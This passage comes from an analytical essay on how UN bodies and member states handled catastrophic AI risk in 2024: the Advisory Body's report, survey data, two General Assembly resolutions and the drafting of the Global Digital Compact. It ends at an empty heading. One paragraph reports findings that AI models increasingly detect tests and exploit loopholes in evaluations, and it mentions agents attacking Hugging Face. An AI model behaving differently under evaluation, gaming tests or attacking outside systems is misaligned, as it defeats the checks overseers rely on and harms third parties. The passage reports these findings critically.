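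No government had to approve either text, and the members needed only what they called a "majority consensus" among themselves. So consensus bargaining among states cannot directly explain why the language about risk got weaker. But members may have anticipated such bargaining. They wrote that they had considered "what could realistically be achieved within a year", and they knew that governments would have to agree to anything they proposed. In its published response to the interim report, the US government urged them to build on the Assembly's resolution of March 2024, and the first shared position it listed was that AI should advance the Sustainable Development Goals.

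### The case for an AI agency

In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body raised loss of control mainly as a reason the world might one day need an agency. It compared several existing institutions and found problems with all of them as models.

The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and they accept inspections in return. Members of the Advisory Body thought this model suited AI poorly. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, and states control much of what is needed to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas AI weapons seemed likely to be cheap and easy to hide.

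That objection is stronger for AI in general than for frontier AI. The final report notes that a given system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive and are arguably the most important to control. It also reports that none of the world's 100 leading computing clusters was in a developing country. A large cluster of specialised chips looks more like a uranium plant than the comparison suggests. The members could still reply that a model, unlike enriched uranium, is cheap to copy once it exists.

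The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization write safety standards that national regulators then apply. This works partly because civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, whereas the same AI model can serve both purposes. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money, equipment and talent, but the Advisory Body's members thought AI needed a more dispersed arrangement. They were more impressed by the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money-laundering without a treaty. Governments review one another's performance, and a country's reputation suffers if it fails to follow the recommendations.

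The UN AI Advisory Body gave two reasons for not recommending an agency: nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. Research could change only the first, since the second is political. Some of those consulted had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Others pointed out that inspectors need something to enforce, so states would have to accept treaty obligations first.

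The Advisory Body made seven proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training and computing, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the other six. Three were mainly about access to the technology, and none would have given the UN authority over any developer.

The members also described what might change their minds: the prospect of uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". They acknowledged that if the world waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. They proposed keeping watch, with the scientific panel commissioning research on the question. But they did not say who would decide that the world had reached one of these thresholds, or how a panel without access to company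 laboratories would know. They described the agency that advocates wanted, including its power to investigate incidents and check compliance, but set no date for creating it.

### The 118 countries

The count of 118 excluded countries comes from the final report. The UN AI Advisory Body took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which governments had joined them. The sample consisted of:

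- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 2019
- the G20's AI principles, also from 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
- the ministerial declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024

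Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven initiatives. The 118 countries that were party to none included 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They included only one of the 23 Eastern European countries and none of the 29 in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which also includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

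The figures depend on which initiatives were counted. The seven countries that were party to all seven are the members of the G7, and no other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count also leaves out regional agreements and work done through the UN, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count as taking part. The 118 countries therefore had no part in the initiatives that the richest countries organised for themselves, though they had not been shut out of every discussion of AI.

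Members argued that the absence of some countries was unfair and also left out subjects such as access to computing power, help with building capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict. This supports the idea that developing countries had other priorities. It is weaker evidence of whether they disbelieved the warnings about frontier AI, but a survey gave the Advisory Body some evidence on that question.

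### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body asked the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy to survey experts on AI risks. The survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The office invited its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had attended the deep dives. During the survey, it added more people through referrals and regional networks, particularly from regions that often had less say in discussions of AI. 348 people from 68 countries answered.

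Half of them were nationals of countries in the Western group, including 72 from the United States. Another 67 were from Africa, 63 from the Asia-Pacific group, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe. A little over a third said they had technical experience of training or developing AI.

The survey asked how concerned people were that AI would cause substantially more serious or widespread harm in the next 18 months. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. They then rated 14 kinds of harm. The UN AI Advisory Body reported these shares of respondents who were concerned or very concerned:

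| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
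| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

The last two were the only harms that fewer than half of respondents were this concerned about. That looks bad for the risk advocates, although malicious use, the other half of their warning, ranked near the top.

In this sample, experts from outside the West worried more about losing control of AI than Western experts did. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave unintended autonomous actions an average of 3.28, compared with 2.95 for the Western group, one of the largest gaps in the survey. The averages for Africa, the Asia-Pacific group and Latin America were all about 3.3. This counts against the view that the worry was a Western export. But the non-Western respondents also worried more about most other harms, and although they seem to have taken loss of control seriously, it came 13th out of 14 on their list.

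The survey cannot show what AI experts in general believed, still less what governments believed. The UN AI Advisory Body called the sample strong and balanced, and it was balanced between men and women and between the Western group and the rest, but it was not random. The organisers invited people they knew, who then suggested others, and people already involved in UN discussions may well share the UN's priorities. The Advisory Body did not publish the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown.

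The 18-month time limit matters even more, because someone who thought AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe by 2040 could honestly have said in May 2024 that they were not concerned about that period. The survey also measured concern, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity. The results therefore show what these experts found urgent in 2024, but very little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

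### What AI researchers disagreed about

A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), did ask about likelihood. Its 2,778 respondents, surveyed in October 2023, had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. About two-thirds nevertheless thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

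These figures also call for caution. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Their answers also changed a great deal with the wording of the question. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that they could take over every occupation until 2116. The questions are so similar that a gap of almost seventy years suggests many respondents had no settled forecast. The survey is also dated, since respondents answered when GPT-4 was the strongest model available to the public.

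Researchers did not agree on the probability of catastrophe, but many, including some optimists, thought the chance was too large to ignore. Diplomats could cite the disagreement to keep the subject out of a text, or the 5% to get it in.

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review commissioned at Bletchley and chaired by Bengio, set out the disagreement for governments. Its interim edition came out in May 2024. The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it.

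The February 2026 edition did not resolve the dispute. It still reported widely differing views on how likely loss of control was, and judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But it also reported new evidence that AI systems were getting better at working on their own, and that models more often distinguished a test from real use and found loopholes in evaluations. A developer might therefore test a dangerous model and find nothing wrong with it. In 2024 much of the argument had been about what future systems might do, but by 2026 both sides could argue about how existing systems behaved. This edition is not the latest evidence either, because it came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

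### Acting before experts agree

If governments would not write catastrophic risk into UN texts because experts disagreed, they required more scientific certainty than they had for some other dangers. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought that unequivocal detection of a stronger greenhouse effect was probably at least a decade away, but governments still signed the climate convention in 1992. They also agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, when scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

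One reply is that governments had a shared assessment to cite in both cases. The climate panel had delivered its first report, and an international group of scientists had published a long review of the ozone layer. When the UN AI Advisory Body looked at past institutions, it argued that countries need a common scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy. Such an assessment can leave the main question open and still give negotiators an agreed account of what is known and what is in doubt, so they do not have to argue about the science themselves.

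In 2024 nothing on AI had that standing at the UN. The Safety Report came closest, but a British ministry had commissioned it, and only 30 countries, the EU and the UN had named experts to its advisory panel. More than 160 UN members had named nobody. The Assembly did not have its own AI panel until 2026.

The Advisory Body did not always follow its own rule, however. Without waiting for any scientific panel, it urged governments to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and said machines should not make decisions to kill. The members could defend this by saying that armies were already using weapons with autonomous functions, and that the objection to them was legal and moral. Nobody had to accept a forecast to agree. Loss of control was still a forecast in 2024, so the case for acting on it depended more on an assessment.

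The reply is harder to reconcile with Bletchley, where governments accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm six months before even the interim Safety Report existed, when experts were just as divided. The lack of an agreed assessment is a good reason for governments not to create inspectors or accept binding limits. It is a much weaker reason to omit a sentence about possible catastrophe, because one saying that experts disagreed would have been accurate.

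## March to July 2024: Two General Assembly resolutions that put development first

While the Advisory Body was still holding its consultations, the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI. The United States led the first, on 21 March 2024, and China led the second, on 1 July. Both passed without a vote, and neither mentions catastrophic risk.

The American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is resolution 78/265. The UN General Assembly recorded 123 sponsors, including China, India and Brazil. All of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration sponsored the resolution, except Rwanda. Russia and Cuba took part in the talks but did not sponsor the resolution, and neither did Mexico.

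The Chinese text, resolution 78/311, is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It began with 28 sponsors, none of them Western and half of them African. By the day of adoption, the General Assembly's list had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. About 100 countries sponsored both texts, so the two resolutions did not represent rival camps.

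### Scope and definitions

Both resolutions cover only the "non-military domain". The exclusion mostly affects autonomous weapons and other uses by armed forces. It was a limited loss for the risk advocates, because companies build frontier models mainly as commercial products. A model that helped a terrorist design a virus, or that escaped its developer's control, would still be within scope.

The March resolution repeatedly uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which sounds closer to the advocates' concerns than its definition is. The UN General Assembly defined such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. Of these, "reliable" comes closest to what an engineer means by safety. The definition does not require that people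 be able to stop or correct a system, or that anyone check it for dangerous abilities, so a chatbot could have most of the listed qualities and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

In July the Assembly used a shorter version of the definition that left out privacy, responsibility and the reference to sustainable development. It added the principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all".

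### What members wrote about severe harm

In the preamble to the March resolution, members listed the risks of designing or using AI improperly or maliciously. Doing so could slow progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, lead to discrimination, damage the reliability of information and undermine human rights. The last risk they listed was that it could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

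That last item is the closest either resolution comes to mentioning catastrophic risk. It could apply equally to an engineered pandemic, a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian, or a wave of fraudulent emails. It does not count as a gain for the advocates, because it mentions neither large-scale harm nor loss of control.

The March resolution also contains some measures that risk advocates would support. Members encouraged testing systems before use, having users and outsiders report incidents, and sharing information about risks, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". That phrase is the resolution's only reference to anything like frontier AI. None of the measures depends on how dangerous a system is.

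The July resolution contains less about AI's risks. Its sentence on improper and malicious use begins like the one in March but omits the list of dangers, stating only that such use "could pose potential risks and challenges". Members also resolved to minimise AI's risks and noted that open-source models have potential risks as well as benefits, without naming any. They did reaffirm the March resolution, so its list of dangers still stood.

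### Counting the paragraphs

The table gives a rough idea of the balance by counting the operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly decides or asks for something. Each paragraph counts once, under the subject of its main request. "Safety" means finding, testing for or reducing faults, misuse and security weaknesses. "Other" includes governance in general, data, business conditions and references to forthcoming UN meetings.

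Paragraph 6 of 78/265 is hard to classify. In it, members encouraged one another to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and listed 17 measures on subjects from testing to copyright. It counts here as safety. Because it is much longer than the other paragraphs, the second column counts each of its 17 measures, and each of the seven in paragraph 4, instead of counting each paragraph once.

| Subject | 78/265, by paragraph | 78/265, with listed measures separate | 78/311, by paragraph |
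|---|---|---|---|
| Development and access | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Human rights | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 35 | 15 |

On the finer count, development and access make up 37% of the March resolution, and human rights and safety 14% each. In the July resolution, development and access make up 80%. Some of these classifications are debatable. Moving watermarking from "other" to safety, and human oversight of automated decisions from human rights to safety, would raise safety to seven items, still little more than half the number for development.

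In July, members wrote that human rights must be respected and asked for action against biased algorithms, but they did so in paragraphs mainly about other subjects, so the last column shows zeros for these topics. Counting paragraphs also measures how much space a topic received, not how strongly the text was worded. The strongest request in either resolution was about human rights.

### Why development came first

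The Assembly considered both drafts under agenda item 13, on follow-up to UN conferences "in the economic, social and related fields", and the March resolution mentions sustainable development in its full title. This framing suited most members because they had accepted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 and were badly behind on them. A sponsor seeking the support of all 193 governments could therefore start from goals they had already agreed to.

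Many members also lacked the means to use AI at all. In the July resolution, the UN General Assembly called poor connectivity and missing skills "a fundamental challenge in many developing countries". It also called eradicating poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development. In March, members had asked for developing countries to get help with data, computing power, affordable technology and finance. A government that lacked these things could see an immediate use for engineers and internet connections, whereas rules for testing frontier models would apply to companies based elsewhere.

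Fu Cong, China's ambassador, introduced the July draft on the grounds that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). The South Centre (2024), a think tank of developing countries' governments, welcomed the resolution as a way to promote cooperation on capacity-building and make AI "ethical, equitable, and beneficial to all".

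The Group of 77 has no joint statement on record from 2024 about either draft, so the best evidence of its members' priorities is what they sponsored. The group insisted on capacity-building after resolution 79/325, which is consistent with that evidence, but this was a year later and concerned a different text.

For China, "access" covered its own dispute with Washington as well as the needs of poorer countries. Both resolutions contain the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The March resolution includes it in a long paragraph about the private sector, while the July resolution makes it a separate call on the international community. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press reported that Fu used this language to criticise a US proposal, announced ten days earlier, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. He said such measures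 did not foster an inclusive business environment (Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*).

The supporters of development won a lot of wording but few commitments. Members agreed to share technology "on mutually agreed terms". The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the General Assembly that this meant voluntarily. Neither resolution specifies a sum of money. The most concrete result was a request in July for the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity. The risk advocates got no equivalent report, but no group obtained an obligation on states or companies.

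### The case for human rights

Those who put human rights first were a separate constituency, worried about what governments and companies were already doing with AI. The Assembly's main concession to them was paragraph 5 of the March resolution, in which members called on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

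Nine civil society groups, including Access Now, Article 19 and Privacy International, strongly praised this clause in a joint statement, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. They wanted states to go further and ban some technologies, such as systems that claim to recognise emotions. They also pointed governments to the work of Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had argued in February that human rights must be at the core of generative AI.

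European governments did not explain their position at the March meeting, where only the United States spoke on the substance of the draft, but their laws are a good indication of it. Eight days earlier, the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, whose rules are partly based on dangers to fundamental rights. In May the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A UN text in similar terms would have supported rules these governments were already introducing at home.

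Mexico shared the European concern. Its delegate tried to speak at the March meeting, but the Assembly's president ruled that the item was closed, so the ambassador circulated the speech as a letter (Vasconcelos (2024), in *Carta de fecha 22 de marzo de 2024 dirigida al Secretario General*). Mexico had joined the consensus because of the commitments to close digital divides and help developing countries, but it regretted that the negotiations had not produced stronger language on human rights or a more explicit reference to international law.

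The two constituencies sometimes had conflicting aims. The nine groups complained of "techno-solutionism", meaning the offer of AI as an answer to problems such as climate change when the real obstacle was a lack of political will. They also thought members had paid too little attention to human rights when writing about the Sustainable Development Goals. A ban on certain systems, or a duty to assess their effects on rights first, could slow a government that wanted to introduce AI quickly.

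This tension may have affected the July resolution, which has no clause about ceasing to use harmful systems. Its sponsors included Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Eritrea, which had not sponsored the March resolution and often resist outside scrutiny of their human rights records. They may have kept the clause out, but it was also less relevant to a resolution on training and finance.

The division was only partial. Derechos Digitales and the other signatories also called for more money to close the digital divide, and Vasconcelos wanted both development assistance and firmer language on rights. Neither he nor the nine groups asked for anything on catastrophic risk.

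### Ranked lower or kept out

Development and human rights clearly ranked above catastrophic risk in 2024, but it is much less clear that these priorities were why catastrophic risk was left out. The March resolution had room to mention it, since the text covers copyright, watermarks, labour markets and the languages in training data. A sentence saying that some experts feared very large-scale harm would not have displaced any of these topics, cost money or stopped a developing country from obtaining a model.

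The Bletchley Declaration had already combined catastrophic harm with development language. Less than five months later, 27 of the 28 governments behind it sponsored a UN resolution that left catastrophic harm out. They probably used the two forums for different purposes, since they are unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger in so short a time.

No public record has come to light of anyone proposing stronger wording on risk and being refused. The official record of the March meeting contains no such proposal, and Mexico did not mention one when it listed its disappointments with the negotiations in some detail. There is also none in press coverage of China's draft, which went through four rounds of consultations, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

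This is weak evidence that nobody tried to include the subject. Diplomats negotiated the March text for months before publishing the draft that the Assembly adopted, so any rejected sentence would most likely appear in earlier versions or in delegates' notes. The sponsors may also have left the subject out because they expected an objection. Russia had told the Security Council in 2023 that the risks were unproven, and the United States wanted a text that Russia would not block.

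The evidence so far only partly supports the priorities explanation. It implies that risk wording would pass if it took nothing away from development or human rights, but there is no sign that anyone proposed such wording to the members. The explanation does account for why so few of them minded its absence. The evidence here gives even less support to the explanation based on drafting procedure. Members accepted by consensus a clause calling on states to stop using certain AI systems, so consensus did not rule out strong language when enough governments wanted it.

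### What the United States wanted

The American government was open to AI safety work in early 2024. President Joe Biden had promised the Assembly in September 2023 to protect citizens from "this most profound risk", according to an Associated Press report in the Tallahatchie News. The following month he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The United States also drafted this resolution, so it was at least as well placed as any other large state to bring frontier risk into a UN text.

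Thomas-Greenfield opened her speech on 21 March by telling the UN General Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her examples were deepfakes in an election year, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs. She then spent longer on the benefits, such as earlier diagnosis of disease and better flood forecasts. She named the Bletchley Declaration among the initiatives that the draft resolution built on, but the draft does not mention it.

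She put the most emphasis on the agreement itself. Her government had consulted more than 120 countries, and she suggested this wide consensus might be the most radical thing about the text. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the resolution would give global support to a "baseline set of principles" for developing and using AI. He also said the United States had gone to the Assembly for "a truly global conversation", according to Lederer's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is...* (2024).

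A broad text had three advantages for Washington. It let the United States shape the first UN resolution on AI before China or anyone else did. It offered developing countries something they wanted while committing the United States to little, since technology transfer would be voluntary. It also left the testing of frontier models to American agencies and a few allies, where the government had more control over who saw the results. No American official said this was the plan, but it fits what they did. Thomas-Greenfield called the resolution "just the first step", according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024), so she may have expected harder subjects to follow.

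The United States still supported AI safety work when it chose the subject of the March 2024 resolution, led the drafting and found more than 120 other sponsors, but the resulting text was about sustainable development. The next administration's rejection of global AI governance therefore cannot explain the resolution's thin wording on AI risk.

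## 2024: The Global Digital Compact and drafting by consensus

While members were passing the two AI resolutions, they were also negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a much longer text on digital technology. It covers internet access, data, online safety and human rights, and AI is the last of its five objectives. Guterres had called for the Compact in 2021, and members planned to adopt it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation. Few records show how the resolutions were drafted, but successive drafts of the Compact are public or leaked, and they show roughly when wording about AI risk was added and removed.

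### From consultations to the silence procedure

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia ran the negotiation as co-facilitators. They listened to delegations, wrote each draft and decided which changes to accept. They began by consulting over 5,000 participants in 15 meetings and expert sessions from February 2023, according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact ‘zero draft’* (2024), a presentation at the UN's trade and development body. An open call in April 2023 brought in more than 400 contributions on behalf of over 6,000 organisations and other bodies.

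The co-facilitators finished the zero draft, the UN's name for a first full text, on 1 April 2024. According to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024), they presented it to member states on 5 April and scheduled the first reading, in which delegations go through a text and ask for changes, to start a week later. They issued a first revision on 15 May and a second on 26 June.

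The people running the negotiation tried to get the third revision agreed through a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed if no delegation objects by a deadline. A single delegation can "break silence" by sending an objection. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) reports that delegations had 72 hours to object and that the General Assembly first used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic.

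The European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that broke the silence by 16 July, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024). Surasky's blog is the most detailed public account of the talks, though he mixes up which of the two AI resolutions the United States led. The EU and the Group of 77 alone speak for about 160 of the UN's 193 members, so the objections were widespread. Surasky writes that members reopened internet governance, AI governance and the system for following up on commitments.

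The talks also became harder to follow. On 19 July, civil society groups complained in their *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that the co-facilitators had not officially published the third revision. Only member states took part from July until a public consultation on 22 August, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024).

A fourth revision went out under the silence procedure in the last week of August, and states objected within about two days. Surasky (2024) lists the objectors as Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), a bulletin from the organisation that runs Germany's .de internet domain, has a slightly different list that includes Eritrea. Both lists include India, Iran and Russia. On 9 September the co-facilitators sent the Assembly's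 president a text with one substantive change and left the remaining disputes to the summit.

### How an objection changes a sentence

They changed only the passage on internet shutdowns, which is an example of how this kind of bargaining works. Under the zero draft, states would refrain from shutdowns and keep any restrictions in line with international law, including the principles of "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination". These four tests stayed in through three revisions. In the fourth, the co-facilitators dropped them and kept only the general reference to law. Some states still objected, so on 9 September the co-facilitators deleted the whole clause on restrictions (Surasky, 2024).

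In the final text, states promise to refrain from internet shutdowns. On paper this is stricter than the earlier wording, because it no longer mentions lawful exceptions. But a government that shuts down the internet during an election will claim an exception anyway, and because the four tests for exceptions were also removed, its critics can't say that it agreed to them in the Compact.

Objectors found it much harder to add wording. In August some of them wanted the Compact to rule out "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council, and to say that technology companies should respect the laws of the countries where they operate. The co-facilitators added neither to the September text. A deletion only requires the other delegations to accept a loss, but new wording can fail if any of them objects. Anyone who wanted to add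 a sentence on catastrophic risk would have faced the same difficulty, especially if they proposed it late.

### The AI chapter, draft by draft

The table compares the AI chapters of four drafts with the text that members adopted. The zero draft is in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, and the first revision is in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The second revision is the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), and a copy of the third circulated as the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024).

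| | Zero draft, 1 April | Rev. 1, 15 May | Rev. 2, 26 June | Rev. 3, 11 July | Adopted, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel's reports | Every six months, with early warnings if necessary | No interval | Annual | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Participants in the dialogue | Experts from AI safety institutes, companies, universities and civil society | Officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Member states | Governments and all stakeholders | Governments and all stakeholders |
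| Frequency of the dialogue | Annual | Annual | Annual | Not specified | Not specified |
| Compatible safety standards as an aim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human oversight of AI as an aim | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money for AI in developing countries | Fund with a $100 million target | Fund starting with $100 million | Fund, no sum | Financing options | Voluntary financing options |

The zero draft was the best version for the risk advocates. The dialogue it proposed would have included government AI safety institutes, like the one the United Kingdom had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. Participants would have worked on risk management and safety frameworks, and promoted standards for non-military AI that came out of "national AI Safety Summits". This would have given the Bletchley process a route into the UN, where the 165 countries absent from Bletchley could take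 part.

The panel's early warning role was the first thing to be cut, between April and May. Developing countries had no obvious reason to want it removed. The South Centre (2024) had welcomed the panel in April as a global early warning system and called the proposal timely. The first revision also replaced the dialogue with a "Contact Group" of officials responsible for AI safety and governance, which might have suited the advocates even better, since these officials would have to carry out any safety policy. Six weeks later, the second revision replaced the Contact Group with a dialogue among member states about "best practices on AI governance", with no mention of safety.

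Until July, drafts of the compact included the aim of compatible "safety standards as well as risk management". In the third revision, the co-facilitators replaced it with sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. They also removed the panel's duty to issue reports, leaving it to promote "scientific understanding" through assessments of impact, risk and opportunity. In August they cut a line that said the dialogue could draw on the panel's work.

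Some of the wording changed in the advocates' favour. Members agreed to promote "robust human oversight of AI systems", an aim that first appeared in June. An advocate could use it to raise loss of control, although it applies equally to a welfare office that lets software reject claims. Members also kept a request that standards organisations uphold safety, among other things. A sentence from the April AI chapter moved to the opening of the Compact, where it covers all emerging technologies. In the adopted United Nations *Global Digital Compact*, members use it to recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

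This is the closest the Compact comes to the advocates' warning, but it does not count as ground gained because it mentions neither large-scale harm nor loss of control. Its wording could equally express concern about children's use of social media. The third revision also limited the whole Compact to the "non-military domain". Earlier drafts had applied that limit only to particular topics, such as AI and cybersecurity.

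### Other groups lost wording too

Other groups also lost their strongest wording, which suggests that consensus bargaining did not work mainly against the risk advocates. The countries that wanted money for AI started with a $100 million fund and ended with a request that the Secretary-General suggest voluntary ways of paying for capacity-building. The adopted text mentions the global fund that the Advisory Body recommended, but only as something for him to consider.

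Technology transfer did a little better. The zero draft included a commitment to promote it, with no conditions in that clause. From May onwards, the commitment covered only transfer "on mutually agreed terms", meaning voluntary transfer. In July developing countries gained a new principle on providing them with finance, capacity-building and technology, but on the same terms. They also lost a sentence from June that said closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means.

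Human rights wording softened in a similar way. In April the co-facilitators proposed asking the Secretary-General for a plan to set up a UN advisory service on digital human rights. By July members merely acknowledged that the UN human rights office was trying to provide such advice "within existing and voluntary resources". The description of the UN's own role in AI governance also weakened, from "central" in April to "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July.

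Most of what negotiators removed from the text was specific enough to hold someone to, such as a sum, a deadline, a reporting interval or a named group of participants. This hurt the advocates more than it might have hurt others, because much of what they wanted at the UN was specific. An early warning system, for example, is harder to set out in general terms than a commitment to promote sustainable development.

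### Who asked for the cuts

No state is on record as asking to remove early warning, the safety institutes or the safety standards. The co-facilitators had cut all three by 11 July, before the first silence procedure ended, so the objections that followed cannot explain the cuts.

Surasky heard that China and the United States clashed over AI, that the EU was more willing than either to accept restrictions, and that developing countries wanted to treat AI as a global good. He does not connect any of these positions to a particular sentence. Two possible motives, both guesses, are that Washington did not want the UN to harmonise safety standards for American companies and that Beijing did not want a dialogue built around institutes that were mostly in Western countries.

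The August record is better because it lists the disputed paragraphs. Five of them concerned AI governance, including those on the scientific panel, the dialogue and the process for setting them up. Surasky thought most of the objections were about old sensitivities, such as human rights and the role of non-governmental groups, and only partly about anything new in AI. DENIC reports that the main complaints were about human rights and internet shutdowns. On either account, nobody was arguing over catastrophic risk by then. The objectors also failed to stop the panel or the dialogue, which the UN General Assembly set up through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

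### What the advocates had wanted

The Global Priorities Institute made the clearest written request to the UN from this period, in a submission to the Advisory Body rather than the co-facilitators. None of the Compact's AI chapters contains any of the submission's main proposals, such as a precautionary principle or rehearsals for AI emergencies. The zero draft comes closest by including early warnings from the panel, but the co-facilitators did not specify what the panel should warn about or how governments should respond.

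Jack Clark had made a more modest request to the Security Council in 2023, that governments learn to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. It fared better at first. The dialogue proposed in April 2024 would have brought safety institutes together to compare safety frameworks, and testing would have been an obvious subject. By July the proposal was only for a general exchange of best practices.

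The organised campaign around the Compact focused on issues other than frontier AI risk. The groups behind the joint brief of 19 July had worked on the process since it began, and they wrote about human rights and internet governance. Thousands of organisations contributed from 2023 on, so the co-facilitators were bound to hear more about connectivity, privacy and rights than about AI catastrophe.

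The consensus procedure may explain only part of this outcome. It fits the loss of the safety wording between April and July fairly well. But the words "catastrophic" and "extinction" were already missing from the AI chapter of the zero draft, which two ambassadors wrote before states began negotiating the text, and no later draft contained a sentence about catastrophe for objectors to remove. The ambassadors may have left the subject out because they expected objections, as the Advisory Body's members perhaps did, or because few governments had asked for it during a year of consultations. The drafts don't show why.

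### Russia's amendment at the summit

The text was still not agreed when leaders met in New York on 22 September. Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact was annexed. The amendment would have added a paragraph stating that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus and North Korea were among the co-sponsors, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), which calls the move a last-minute attempt to derail adoption.

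Other members had bargained all summer, but this time the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, which meant refusing to consider it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Souter (2024) wrote in *Inside the Digital Society* that the attempt to amend "made little headway". Members then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the result.

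The Compact therefore counts as a consensus text, although members had to vote to protect it. In July the objectors included the EU, the Group of 77 and the United States, and an agreement without them would have been of little value. In September only six other states voted with Russia, and most members preferred a finished text to Russia's approval. If most governments had wanted a sentence on catastrophic risk, a handful of opponents could not have kept it out indefinitely.

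### The matched case of autonomous weapons

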